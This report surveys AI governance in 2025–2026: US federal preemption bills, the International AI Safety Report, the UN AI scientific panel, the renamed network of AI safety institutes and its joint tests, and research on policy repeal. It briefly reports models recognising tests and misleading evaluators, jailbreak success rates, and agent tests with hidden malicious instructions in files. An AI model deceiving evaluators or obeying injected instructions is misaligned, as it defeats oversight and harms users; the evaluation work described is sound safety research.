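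Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, opposed it. So did Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president, Brad Carson, objected that the bill would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. The chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for a productive dialogue.

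On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote that the industry would use the clause in court to strike down other state laws. They were concerned about the line between development and use. If a state required chatbots to stop encouraging self-harm, the law would govern a product in use, but a developer might have to retrain its model to comply and could argue that the state was therefore regulating development.

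Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Section 9(b) would bar states from creating "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This ban is narrower than the one in the June draft, but it covers most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do.

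On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan released an outline that changed the clause to "floor preemption", under which federal law would override state protections weaker than the bill's and leave stronger ones in place. If Congress required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, for example, the July version would bar states from setting their own deadlines. The November version would override California's 15-day deadline but allow New York to keep its 72-hour deadline and any state to require reports within 24 hours.

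Floors are harder to apply when laws differ in more than one respect. One state might demand reports within 24 hours but only when someone has died, while the federal rule allowed 72 hours but covered every serious break-in. A court would probably have to decide which protects people more. Trahan had not published the full text by 29 November, so it was not clear who would make that decision or how.

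Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to help build new AI with little human involvement. Industry has less reason to support this version, since a floor would not give companies the single set of rules they wanted. Schruers told the December panel that the goal was a "harmonized national approach", not preemption for its own sake. Butler argued that Congress could achieve the same consistency by matching the strongest state protections.

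### After the November 2026 elections

The Democrats' victory makes a federal ceiling on state AI laws much less likely. They will control both chambers from 3 January 2027, and opposition to the June draft came largely from Democrats, unions and consumer groups. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it.

A federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, is not much easier to enact. Senate rules generally require 60 votes to end debate, and Democrats hold 56 seats. Trump, who had asked for a minimally burdensome standard, could veto a bill that preserved the strictest state laws. At the 1 December panel, Fiefia and Butler both doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year, and Schruers expected only some movement.

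The results in the states may matter sooner. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Democratic governors are less likely than Utah's Republican senators to drop a bill because of a letter from Trump's White House, and the new attorneys general could defend their states' AI laws if the Justice Department sued. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress meets.

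## International scientific assessment of AI

No US president could cancel the International AI Safety Report, because the United States never ran it. In this scientific assessment, experts review existing research and tell governments what it has established, what is still uncertain and where specialists disagree. They run no experiments of their own and leave policy choices to governments.

Governments want scientific assessments of AI because the evidence tends to arrive late. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

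Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and co-chairs a newer United Nations scientific panel on AI. The US government took part in the report until at least July 2025 but did not back the 2026 edition, and it voted against the UN panel.

### How the International AI Safety Report works

In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, 30 countries agreed to support an independent international report on the risks and abilities of the most advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to produce it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*. A UK government press release from January 2025 lists the United States among the countries that backed the mandate. Bengio delivered an interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), to the Seoul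 summit in May 2024. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, nine days after Trump took office.

A team of more than 30 people now writes the report under Bengio. Outside specialists read early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers consider all the comments but decide for themselves what to change. The project's rules, published by the UK government (2024), call for an effort to reach consensus and allow the report to note dissenting views where differences remain.

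Governments have less control over this report than over those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries they approve line by line. A government that dislikes the AI report can withhold its support but cannot delay publication.

Britain provides most of the administration. In 2026 the AI Security Institute supplied nine of the 14 people in the secretariat, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, supplied the other five. The British government has agreed with the participating countries to go on providing the secretariat until they settle on a long-term international home. (The government's own web page for the 2025 edition is marked "withdrawn", but only because the report has moved to its own site.)

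### Two editions and two updates

| Publication | Date | Subject | Contributors | Countries with an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edition | January 2025 | Risks of general-purpose AI, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment | 96 experts | 30 |
| First update | October 2025 | New abilities and their effect on risks | 18 writers and the chair | 30 |
| Second update | November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management | 13 writers and the chair | 30 |
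| Second edition | February 2026 | "Emerging risks" from the most capable systems | Over 100 experts | 29 |

A yearly schedule proved too slow for the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). Bengio's team finished the first edition on 5 December 2024, but before it came out, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio had to add a note warning that AI had gained abilities since his team wrote the text.

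Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, introduced shorter updates, reasoning that significant changes can happen within months or even weeks. The October update reported that, in a few laboratory studies, models had recognised that they were being tested and misled their evaluators. In November, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that skilled attackers with ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. They also found that the number of companies with safety frameworks had more than doubled during 2025.

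The second edition, at 220 pages, covers fewer subjects than the first. Bengio and his co-writers limited it to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. They also dropped the separate chapters on market concentration and on the gap between countries in AI research, and added forecasts of how AI might develop by 2030 and a chapter on how societies can withstand harm from AI.

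The Trump administration was also removing some of the missing subjects, such as bias and the environment, from federal AI policy. This overlap is weak evidence that Washington influenced the report. Privacy and copyright are missing too, and the Action Plan did not recommend deleting those. The writers said they wanted to concentrate on the most uncertain risks and to complement the UN panel, which would cover the wider effects of AI. They also kept a chapter on losing control of AI, a danger missing from CAISI's list of tasks.

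### The United States drops out

The United States was still on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* as of 4 July 2025, after the change of president. Its member in January had been Saif Khan of the Commerce Department. The UK government's July panel list gave the US nominee as Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the same department. Both of the report's autumn updates still gave the number of countries as 30.

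The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February 2026, lists advisers from 29 countries. The United States is the only country on the 2025 list that is missing from the 2026 one. The change was easy to overlook because the new edition describes its advisers as coming from over 30 "countries and international organisations", a total that includes the UN, the European Union and the OECD.

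Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not explain the decision when the report came out, so it is unclear whether officials objected to something in the text or wanted to stay out of such projects. American conduct at the UN makes the second explanation more likely. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that in a Security Council debate in September 2025, the United States strongly opposed "any and all" multilateral initiatives on governing AI. That month no US official spoke at a meeting on AI "red lines" during the General Assembly, Axios (2025) reported. The policy had exceptions, such as the American testing office's continued work with the British one.

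The withdrawal had little visible effect on the report. The second edition came out about a year after the first, in time for the India AI Impact Summit that month. No American body had been part of the secretariat, so the project did not lose staff or a host. American researchers also stayed, and the 2026 writers include people from Harvard, Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the text again, joined by OpenAI, which was not on the 2025 list of reviewers. The writers did not publish the American comments on the drafts, so the effect of those comments is harder to judge.

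### The UN's scientific panel

In a September 2024 report, a temporary advisory body on AI recommended a permanent scientific panel. The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 through Resolution 79/325, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The same resolution set up a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the subject. That day, the United States cast the only vote against an unrelated text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

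The panel has 40 members, who must report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, and Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 to the General Assembly. The members come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity, not as delegates. Two are from the United States and two from China, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute.

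On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. It would probably have approved the list without a recorded vote if the United States had not asked for one. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Newsday noted that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

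The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

The objection misdescribes the panel, which can only publish assessments, but it has more force against what might follow from them. When the panel's first report came out, Guterres told governments not to wait before agreeing on common rules for AI. An administration that wants no international rules has some reason to resist a panel whose findings others will use to argue for them. But the United States also gave up a chance to influence how the panel works. Britain, which voted in favour, used the same meeting to ask the members to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreement,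 and to publish those procedures.

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its scope is much wider than that of the second edition of the Safety Report. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair and a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, said the panel had included only findings on which scientists broadly agreed, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That rule makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it tends to keep out the newest evidence, which scientists have had the least time to check.

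The panel found that AI's abilities were advancing faster than scientists could understand them or governments could adapt, and that few methods existed for controlling highly autonomous systems. It also linked chatbots that reinforce users' existing beliefs to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Most countries, including rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

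### Have governments used the reports?

Governments have received the International AI Safety Report. Bengio's team presented the first edition at the Paris summit in February 2025, and the second was due to appear at the India summit a year later. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, hoped in his foreword to the second edition that it would help shape national strategies. Australia's industry department has a page on the first edition, which it updated as late as June 2026. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) names the country's representative and the Australian groups that contributed.

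None of this shows that these assessments changed any government's decisions. US state laws on frontier developers cover some of the same ground, but they drew largely on Biden's executive order and existing company practices. The International AI Safety Report 2026, published that February, said that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn voluntary practices into law, so it seems to have described legislation more than prompted it.

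Bengio told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio*, that he did not expect the Indian summit to produce international treaties, but that such meetings help countries coordinate informally. The report recommends no policies, so a government can accept all its findings without acting on them.

The UN panel has a more direct route to governments. It sent its preliminary report to all 193 member states before the first Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations, the panel's work will also feed into the 2027 high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement on digital technology that called for more inclusive governance of AI. This does not mean the Dialogue will produce anything that binds governments, and the United States has made clear that it does not want it to.

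### What American support was worth

CSIS thought American opposition cast doubt on the Dialogue's future and significance. The same doubt applies to the scientific work behind it. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. If the scientists identify a danger in the most advanced systems, the US government is usually best placed to act on it. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the group behind the meeting on red lines, told Axios he wanted the United States to support this work more publicly.

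The report continued because it did not depend on US support. Its writers had full control of the text, Britain ran its office, and the advisers gave only technical feedback. US support had also achieved little while it lasted. The United States officially backed the first edition, but that did not soften Vance's speech in Paris two weeks later.

The independence argument better explains why the report survived, but it does not show that the report can do its job as well without the United States. The most serious problem may be a lack of evidence, because the report can summarise only what others make available. The American testing office now publishes so little that the next writers may have to rely more on the companies' own safety documents and on the British institute.

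The report also depends on Britain's willingness to host it. It is based on a summit agreement, and a British government could withdraw as easily as the American one did. The UN panel is more secure because its members' terms run until 11 February 2029 and no single country can revoke a General Assembly resolution.

The International AI Safety Report counts as kept in both December 2025 and December 2026. It has lost one of its 30 governments and no longer covers several subjects, but its purpose, chair and host are the same. The UN panel did not exist in January 2025, so it counts as an addition. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

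## The international network of AI safety institutes

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union set up a network to make their tests of AI models compatible. Its members are government institutes and offices that measure what AI models can do and how well their safeguards work. If members used the same methods, officials in Kenya or Australia could rely on a British test instead of paying to repeat it. The network still operates in 2026, but its name no longer includes the word "safety".

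### From Seoul to San Francisco

Ten countries and the EU agreed on the idea of the network on 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit where companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the countries as Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. When it announced the agreement, the UK government said the countries would align their work on research, standards and testing. The statement was not a treaty and created no legal duties.

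The network first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, sixteen days after Trump won the presidential election, with the United States as its first chair. Kenya was a founding member although it had not signed in Seoul, while Germany and Italy were not founding members. The mission statement, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED) as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), described the members as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety. They would work on research, testing, guidance and inclusion, according to ANSA's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes makes debut* (2024). They would also propose ways to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

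A week later, Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, asked whether this cooperation would last. He cited doubts about the US institute's future and signs that Britain might not require developers to submit their models for testing.

### Three joint tests

Members ran three joint exercises, mainly to learn how to test together and not to rate particular models.

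| | First (October–November 2024) | Second (presented February 2025) | Third (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two as agents for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking; all unnamed |
| Subject | Maths, reading, general questions | Safeguards against five kinds of harm | Fraud, data leaks, hacking |
| Languages | 14 in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 for fraud and data leaks |
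| Who led | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| US role | Joint leader | None | None, but members used US code |

#### One model, three scores

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same questions. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), two of the three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. This mattered little because the institutes were testing their own procedures.

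On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore scored the model at 89.9% and the United States at 96.4%, although both had shown it the same eight worked examples. The teams shared their code and transcripts and traced the difference to two settings, which controlled how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and the maximum length of the model's response. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, while Britain's was 94.8%.

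The institutes' scores differed on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, because they deliberately wrote different prompts. They measured F1, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gives). The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and scored 82.7. Singapore gave basic instructions with four examples and scored 77.5. Britain gave basic instructions without examples and scored 73.3.

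These results are a stronger argument for the network than its mission statement. If Britain had tested one model and the United States another, a reader could have mistaken a nine-point difference caused by the prompts for a difference between the models. Both prompts were reasonable, since a basic prompt is closer to what an ordinary user would write, while a refined one gives a better idea of the most the model can do. The institutes therefore reported results from several prompting methods and documented their choices.

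The US institute also ran a test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Members concluded that they needed native speakers to help write and check multilingual tests, and the next exercise focused on this.

#### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the network's second testing exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), which members presented in Paris on 11 and 12 February 2025. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea. The United States was the only member that did not take part. The US institute also stayed away from the Paris summit that month, but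 neither document explains why it missed the test.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including French, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and a separate AI model judged each answer. People who knew the language then checked the model's judgments and overrode them where they disagreed. Japan and Australia repeated some tests on their own systems.

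On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably.

The AI judge was less reliable than its average suggests. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. The disagreement rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, a model gave a warning and then harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. An institute that relied only on AI judges could therefore overstate how safe a model was, and by more in some languages than in others.

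Some prompts also did not test the same thing in every country, because laws differ. One Cantonese prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would have been harmless there.

#### Agents

The third exercise tested AI agents, which use tools and take several steps to complete a task. Nine of the ten members took part, again without the United States, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

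*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks in each of nine languages. In some, the agent was asked to do something harmful, such as submitting an application under a false identity. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. In a third kind, the request was innocent but vague or risky, for example because several people had the same name as the intended recipient of private information. All the tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage.

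One model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. These figures are a poor measure of danger because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or, on the vague requests, by being unable to use its tools. Similarly, Canada's reviewers found that agents sometimes resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at following any instructions in Farsi. The reviewers expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

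For the hacking tests, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia first ran two open models with identical settings to check that their systems matched. Each then changed one setting at a time. They used the US institute's version of Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level security puzzles, and Intercode, a set of 79 easier puzzles. Agents had ten attempts at each puzzle.

The choice of benchmark affected agents' success far more than any other setting. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), made almost no difference. Chance had a large effect. On 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so an institute that allowed only one attempt per puzzle could have reported either result.

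Mistakes in the tests also lowered the scores. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's.

The report's detailed analysis found that Model E got worse as the testers raised the temperature, which makes answers more random, while Model F was barely affected. The report's list of key findings and UK AISI's summary reverse the two models. The detailed analysis is more likely to be right because it gives figures for Model E's decline.

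The exercises produced useful lessons but did not establish that one government could rely on another's tests of the most capable new models. They used public benchmarks, mostly on models that anyone could download. Such tests don't require a developer to share an unreleased model with several governments, which is the harder problem.

### A new name and a new coordinator

Members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference. They confirmed that the network would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, lists the same ten members that the network had at its launch.

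The network's new name dropped both "AI Safety" and "Institutes". MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their institutes, but Australia, Canada and Singapore had not.

The stated aims changed too. In 2024 members had promised to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and find ways to reduce them. The British announcement instead discusses measuring AI's "capabilities" and building public trust so that more people adopt the technology. It does not mention risk, and uses "safety" only in the network's old name. Members had always meant to work on common test methods, so the change was mainly in the purpose of those methods.

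The United States hosted the San Diego meeting, although it had missed two joint tests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) also credits the US institute with founding the network. NIST wanted American participation to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and said the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests".

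### Guidance for evaluators

In February 2026 the network published the results of the San Diego discussions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement, which are modest but reflect problems the institutes had seen when evaluations didn't follow them. For example, evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they begin, publish enough detail for others to repeat the test, state how uncertain their results are, and consider different languages and cultures.

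Members of the network, which was founded to help governments understand risk, left five questions open. One was whether evaluators should use "risk models", which explain how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. Some evaluators already used them, but others pointed out that many tests, such as those on public benchmarks, do not measure risk.

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments. It addresses the problem behind the SQuAD scores by separating how a model produces its answers from how evaluators grade them. Under the guidance, evaluators should grade every model the same way. They may vary the prompts to find the best each model can do, but should record what they tried and why.

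An evaluator who keeps refining prompts on the same questions will end up with an inflated score, so the guidance recommends dividing the questions into three sets. With a benchmark of 200 questions, an evaluator might explore the model's behaviour on 4, refine the prompts on 146 and keep 50 unseen for the final score. These proportions are only a rule of thumb. Evaluators should also check AI judges against human judgements, which the second and third exercises had shown to be necessary.

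The guidance leaves out tests of safeguards, most of the special problems of testing agents, studies of whether AI helps people do things they otherwise could not, and how to interpret results. A government worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons needs all of these. The members planned to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

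The guidance is voluntary, but it may help companies comply with other rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires tests to be valid and reproducible, and the network's guidance explains some of the steps involved. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) made the guidance available to Australian evaluators on 24 July.

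Individual members also wrote papers on the open questions. Singapore's institute discussed testing whole AI systems, and France's suggested starting from the decision that a test is meant to inform. Canada's paper, *What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, argued for openness about methods but for withholding details that would help someone build weapons or bypass safeguards. It lists the EU's AI Office as the other contributor to the series. The United States did not contribute a paper.

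### Does the United States still take part?

The United States was still a member in July 2026, but UK AISI did not say in its account of the Seoul meeting whether American officials attended. The clearest evidence of American activity is from the previous winter, when the US institute hosted the San Diego meeting and NIST promised to stay involved.

American influence on the guidance is easier to see. The members built on existing work, "most notably" NIST's draft guidelines on automated testing, which they refer evaluators to throughout. They also cite a joint paper by the US and British institutes on analysing test records. The US institute has therefore helped to write the network's methods, although it has not taken part in its tests since 2024.

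Staying in the network fits the administration's wider aims better than leaving would have. The administration opposed other international work on AI, but Lutnick had told the US institute to secure American dominance of international standards. The network gives the US a place to promote its methods, and the other members cannot impose rules on American companies.

The network counts as repurposed in December 2025, and the evidence up to July 2026 supports the same label for December 2026. The answer is yes to two of the four questions about survival. All ten members still stand by the agreement, which is the closest a voluntary body comes to legal force, and they still carry out its work. The network has partly lost its original purpose, because members still seek common methods but no longer give reducing AI's risks as the reason. The answer to the remaining question is no, because the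 network has never bound anyone.

The network arguably counts as kept, since most of its technical work would have been much the same under the old name. But the second and third exercises dealt with crime, fraud and hacking, while the 2026 guidance is mainly about measuring what models can do. If members publish guidance on testing agents for dangerous behaviour, the network will be closer to its original purpose than its new name suggests.

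## What research on US policy repeal finds

Eight groups of AI measures are too few to show why some lasted and others did not. Political scientists have studied the same question using thousands of older American measures, mainly executive orders, federal agencies and spending programmes. The counts below all end by January 2021, so they cannot explain what Trump did in 2025, but they give typical rates of repeal and some likely causes. Each cause leads to a testable prediction about AI measures.

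### Executive orders

Some executive orders last only until the other party wins the White House. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed this in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*.

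*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) examined the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. Thrower used survival analysis, which estimates how likely something is to end at a given moment if it has lasted until then, to separate the fixed features of an order from the changing political climate around it. Foster's *Persistent unilateral action* briefly summarizes her work, listing as factors the strength of the order's basis in statute, the political drawbacks for the president who signed it, and how far that president agreed with Congress and with the sitting president. Orders signed when the other party held Congress lasted longer. Thrower argues that presidents moderate such orders to avoid provoking Congress, which leaves their successors less to object to.

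*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) extended an earlier dataset to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 executive orders. Presidents had never revoked 74% of them. On average, an order had an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, though even these presidents left most inherited orders in place. It was about 3 points higher for orders issued when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress.

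Lowande and Poznansky repeated Thrower's analysis with corrected data and got broadly similar results, but several effects shrank or changed direction depending on which other variables they included. The effect of disagreement between the signing president and the later one held up best, which makes it the most trustworthy finding. Many revocations also remove outdated orders. In 1986, a single order by Ronald Reagan cancelled more than 360 others that the White House called "obsolete or inactive", about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. Presidents of the same party as the signer made most of the revocations, and the signers themselves made 29%.

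Based on these averages, Biden's AI order would probably have survived, but Trump revoked it within hours of taking office. That may reflect the broader reversals of 2025 more than anything specific to AI. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents change one another's orders, reports that George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's on taking office, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. On 20 January 2025, Trump cancelled 78 presidential actions. That figure includes memoranda, so the comparison is rough, but the earlier averages almost certainly understate the risk to anything Biden signed.

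Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2025 and 2026, and Democrats take over Congress on 3 January 2027. If the effect of one-party control applies to AI orders, a Democrat who succeeds Trump should revoke a larger share of the AI orders Trump signed before that date than of those he signs after it.

### What a revocation cannot undo

Lowande and Poznansky argue that some orders last because a successor cannot easily reverse their effects. Revoking an order to sell public land, for example, does not return land already sold. They classed an order as hard to undo if it released government property or secrets, moved or altered property, or assigned property or staff to a purpose. Orders that only asked for advice or set procedures did not qualify. They sorted 63% of the orders by a keyword search of titles and read the rest. On a trial sample, they agreed 89% of the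 time.

About 41% of all presidential orders were hard to undo. Presidents had revoked 21% of these, compared with 30% of the others. Hard-to-undo orders were a majority until the early 1950s, but have made up about one in five orders since the Reagan administration.

Order 14110 mostly directed agencies to produce guidelines, reports and proposed rules, so under this scheme it looks easy to undo. The same reasoning suggests that work agencies finished before January 2025 should last longer than instructions for further work. For example, NIST's published guidelines should have outlasted duties that still depended on a future rule or a yearly instruction. The prediction is wrong if agencies withdrew finished documents as readily as they dropped unfinished tasks.

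### Agencies

The belief that federal agencies never close comes partly from a flawed sample. Herbert Kaufman reported in 1976 that only 27 of 421 agencies had closed. Lewis (2002) pointed out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that Kaufman had left out every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, which excluded many short-lived agencies.

Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, the government's directory, to track 426 agencies set up between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 had closed. He gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. On average, about 3.9% of the existing agencies closed each year.

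He then estimated what raised or lowered the risk of closure in a given year, holding other factors constant.

| Circumstance | Effect on the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| The president's party differs from that of the president when the agency began | About 67% higher |
| One party holds the presidency and Congress | About twice as high |
| Congress created the agency by statute | About half as high |

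The risk was highest when control of the whole government had passed from one party to the other. Lewis put that increase at 236%, but he seems to have added separate percentages, although effects in his type of model multiply. His coefficients imply a risk nearly five times that of an agency under divided government with no change of party.

A common explanation for these effects is that each person or body that must agree to a repeal gives a measure's defenders another chance to block it. Closing an agency that Congress created takes a new statute, which the agency's supporters on the relevant committees can delay. They are more likely to have the power to do so when the parties share control of government. The Congressional Review Act speeds up votes to overturn agency rules, but it does not remove the need for agreement.

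Two predictions follow. First, among measures in force in January 2025, the administration should have ended or weakened a smaller share of those required by statute than of those based on an order or a department's decision. Second, it should end or weaken a smaller share of the remaining measures in 2027 and 2028, when it faces a Democratic Congress, than it did in the previous two years. *Between Two Fires* supports the second prediction. It finds that from 1955 to 2013, presidents were less likely to change existing orders when they faced opposition in Congress or public disapproval.

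Foster disputes how much the statute itself contributes to a policy's survival. He argues that strong interest groups persuade Congress to pass a law, while weak ones settle for what a president can do alone, so laws may outlast orders because they had stronger supporters from the start. He accepts that laws may also be harder to repeal. The objection applies to Lewis's figures too, since an agency that could win a statute probably had more political support to begin with. Congress has never written the US testing institute into law, which may have weakened the institute or may reflect how weak its support already was.

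That institute's survival is a weak test. Even if its yearly risk of closure had been five times the average, or about 19%, it would have had roughly a 65% chance of lasting two years.

### Beneficiaries and sunk costs

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) found in *After Enactment* that Congress commonly restructures or ends federal programmes, and argued that it is most likely to do so when its party make-up differs substantially from that of the Congress that created them. In a Niskanen Center interview, the political scientist Eric Patashnik cited their estimate that a programme has a 4 to 5% chance of changing or ending in each of its first ten years, the period when he said programmes were most vulnerable. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths would change or end within the decade.

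Programmes that survive have often acquired defenders. Research on policy feedback, including Patashnik's 2008 book *Reforms at Risk* and his other work on what happens to reforms after enactment, studies how a policy changes the politics around it. Tens of millions of people draw Social Security pensions, for example, and vote with that in mind. The effect has limits. Patashnik and Zelizer call Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, a tremendous political success, but note that it did not lead Congress to cover other groups, which some of its sponsors had hoped it would do.

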